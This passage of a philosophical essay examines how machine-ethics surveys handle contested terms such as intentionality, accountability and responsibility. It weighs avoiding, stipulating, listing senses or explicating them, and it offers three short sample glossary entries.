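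"Intentionality" does not qualify, because having it is not an achievement. A memory of Paris has it simply by being about Paris. The word also has two senses, so someone who says that the words on a train ticket have intentionality, meaning that they are about something, is not disagreeing with someone who says that a wave of the hand was intentional, meaning that it was done on purpose. Searle and Dennett do disagree about aboutness, but they disagree about what it is and what can have it, not about which of several achievements deserves the name.

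"Accountability" does not qualify as a whole either, because an engineer who keeps logs need not think that political scientists misuse the word. Accountability as a virtue, as Bovens called it, is a better candidate. It expresses approval, it combines qualities such as openness and fairness that people can rank differently, and its standards vary from job to job. But an example that everyone accepts is hard to find. Hardly anyone who argues about accountability today appeals to the property counts that William I demanded, even though engineers could claim to have inherited the record those counts involved, and political scientists the duty to present it to somebody.

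Moral responsibility comes closest to meeting Gallie's conditions. Almost everyone in the debate accepts a normal adult human as a clear example of a responsible agent, but they weigh that person's features differently. Himma emphasises consciousness, Véliz emphasises the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and Shoemaker, in his account of accountability, emphasises regard for others. The fit is imperfect because Gallie's first condition requires the concept to credit an achievement, and being responsible for a patient's death is not one. We would have to extend the condition to include disapproval.

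Gallie left open whether everyone could accept a single description of the central concepts of ethics. He noted that philosophers usually assumed they could, but gave two reasons for doubt. First, when one person says "he was a good husband", another may agree that the man was faithful and hard-working but still have reservations. Second, many duties depend on contested ideas such as social justice, so people who disagree about justice may also disagree about what their duties are.

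If moral responsibility is contested in this way, a survey should describe the main rival views and explain what each view's supporters find important in the shared example. Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would treat rival uses as helpful criticism of their own, which would improve the argument. He also considered that people who no longer expected to persuade their opponents might try to get rid of them.

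### Four things a survey can do

A writer can avoid the word, as Tolmeijer and colleagues mostly did. Müller went further and decided against a separate discussion of machine ethics because he doubted that the term had a consistent meaning. On weak versions, a machine can "have an ethics" without reflecting or perhaps even acting, while strong versions require artificial moral agents, which may not exist yet. He still discussed whether artificial systems could be moral agents under another heading, so avoiding the term did not remove the hard question. Replacing a word can also leave the difficulty in place. IEEE preferred "autonomous and intelligent systems" to the vague term "AI", but then had to explain "autonomous" and "intelligent", which it admitted were inherently difficult to define.

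A writer can also stipulate a meaning, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson did in a blog post to help people interpret AI principles from the OECD, an international economic organisation. Bryson (2019) defined responsibility as a property that a society assigns to individuals for their actions and for failing to act when expected to. She wrote that a family may hold a dog responsible for knowing where to pee, but a government holds only legal persons responsible. This definition suits principles that governments have signed because it directs attention to whom the law will hold responsible. But Bryson also equated having responsibility with being a moral agent, which seems to make the dog a moral agent within the family. And if responsibility is whatever a society assigns, it is hard to say what is wrong when a society assigns it to an innocent person.

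Governments can stipulate meanings together. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* gives one agreed definition for each term it covers. It defines autonomy as a system's independence from human involvement and its ability to operate without human intervention, which is much closer to Sullins's meaning than "self-government" is. The experts who drew up the first edition left out terms that legislators were still debating, which makes agreement easier, and the Council accepted that the two legal systems might sometimes need different definitions. When the experts asked for comments, they received none on 24 of the 65 terms. They took this as evidence of an emerging consensus, but it might also mean that any objections were too weak to prompt a comment.

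A survey can instead list several meanings of each word. Cheong and colleagues did something like this for "agent" in 2026. Sorting the meanings by discipline can hide disagreements within a discipline. For example, the IEEE glossary's philosophy entry for accountability quotes Shoemaker's 2011 article but not Smith's reply, so an engineer reading it would not learn that the reply exists. Sorting by sense works better, as Porter and colleagues showed when they adapted Hart's list to AI. It groups a lawyer's use of a word with a programmer's when both mean "caused it".

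Surveys with a narrower subject need fewer meanings. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review that cites Tolmeijer and colleagues, covers reinforcement learning, a technique that trains programs with rewards and punishments. People in that field commonly call the learning system an agent, without having to decide whether it has mental states. This technical meaning does not settle whether such an agent could be responsible for anything.

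The most ambitious option is explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one chosen for a purpose. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he said the new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses, have exact rules, be fruitful, and be as simple as those aims allow. One of his examples was "fish", a word people once applied to whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because it let them state more general truths about the remaining animals, not because they had discovered that earlier speakers were wrong about what "fish" meant.

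A hospital could explicate "accountable" to audit its software. It might call a system accountable if the records show who or what made each change to the waiting list, who approved it and when, and if nobody can alter a record without leaving a trace. An auditor could test this by making 50 trial changes and checking the records. The new concept is exact, fairly simple and useful to the auditor, but it resembles the old one much less closely, because the hospital could pass the test and still refuse to speak to a patient's family. A new name such as "traceable" would keep people from thinking the audit had settled more than it did.

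Many of the formulas for blame and responsibility are also explications, and their familiar names create the same danger. No single formula is likely to do every job on Himmelreich and Köhler's list.

### Three short entries

For a general survey of machine ethics, a list of senses is probably the best choice. It could be as short as this:

- **Accountability:** In politics and law, a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In computing, a property of a system whose records let people trace actions to whoever performed them. Many philosophers use the word for being properly open to blame or sanctions, but Floridi and Sanders use it for being an agent that is the source of something good or evil.
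- **Responsibility:** Having a duty, having caused something, having the abilities that blame presupposes, or being properly open to blame, punishment or a claim for compensation. One of these can apply without the others.
- **Intentionality:** In the philosophy of mind, the property of being about something. Elsewhere, usually the property of being done on purpose. Some writers on robots use it for behaviour that only looks purposeful.

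The entries take fewer than 200 words and would have prevented anyone from using a definition of aboutness to explain Sullins's requirement. After giving the entries, a survey could state which sense it will use and keep to it.

One-sentence definitions leave out a great deal. The entry for accountability adopts Bovens's view of consequences over Lindberg's. It omits accountability as a virtue, which is what many politicians mean by the word. It also does not specify how precise the records must be, which leaves open whether a system is accountable if its records can only narrow the culprit down to two clerks.

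The entry for responsibility uses the word "properly" without saying what makes blame proper, which leaves out most of the philosophy. Smith, Shoemaker and Himma could therefore all accept the entry, but the patient's family could not use it to decide whether blaming the clerk would be fair.

The entry for intentionality separates two questions about the waiting-list agent but answers neither: whether its records are about patients, and whether it removed a patient on purpose. The entry also omits the difference between doing something intentionally and intending to do it, a difference that could affect how an inquiry judges the hospital's managers.
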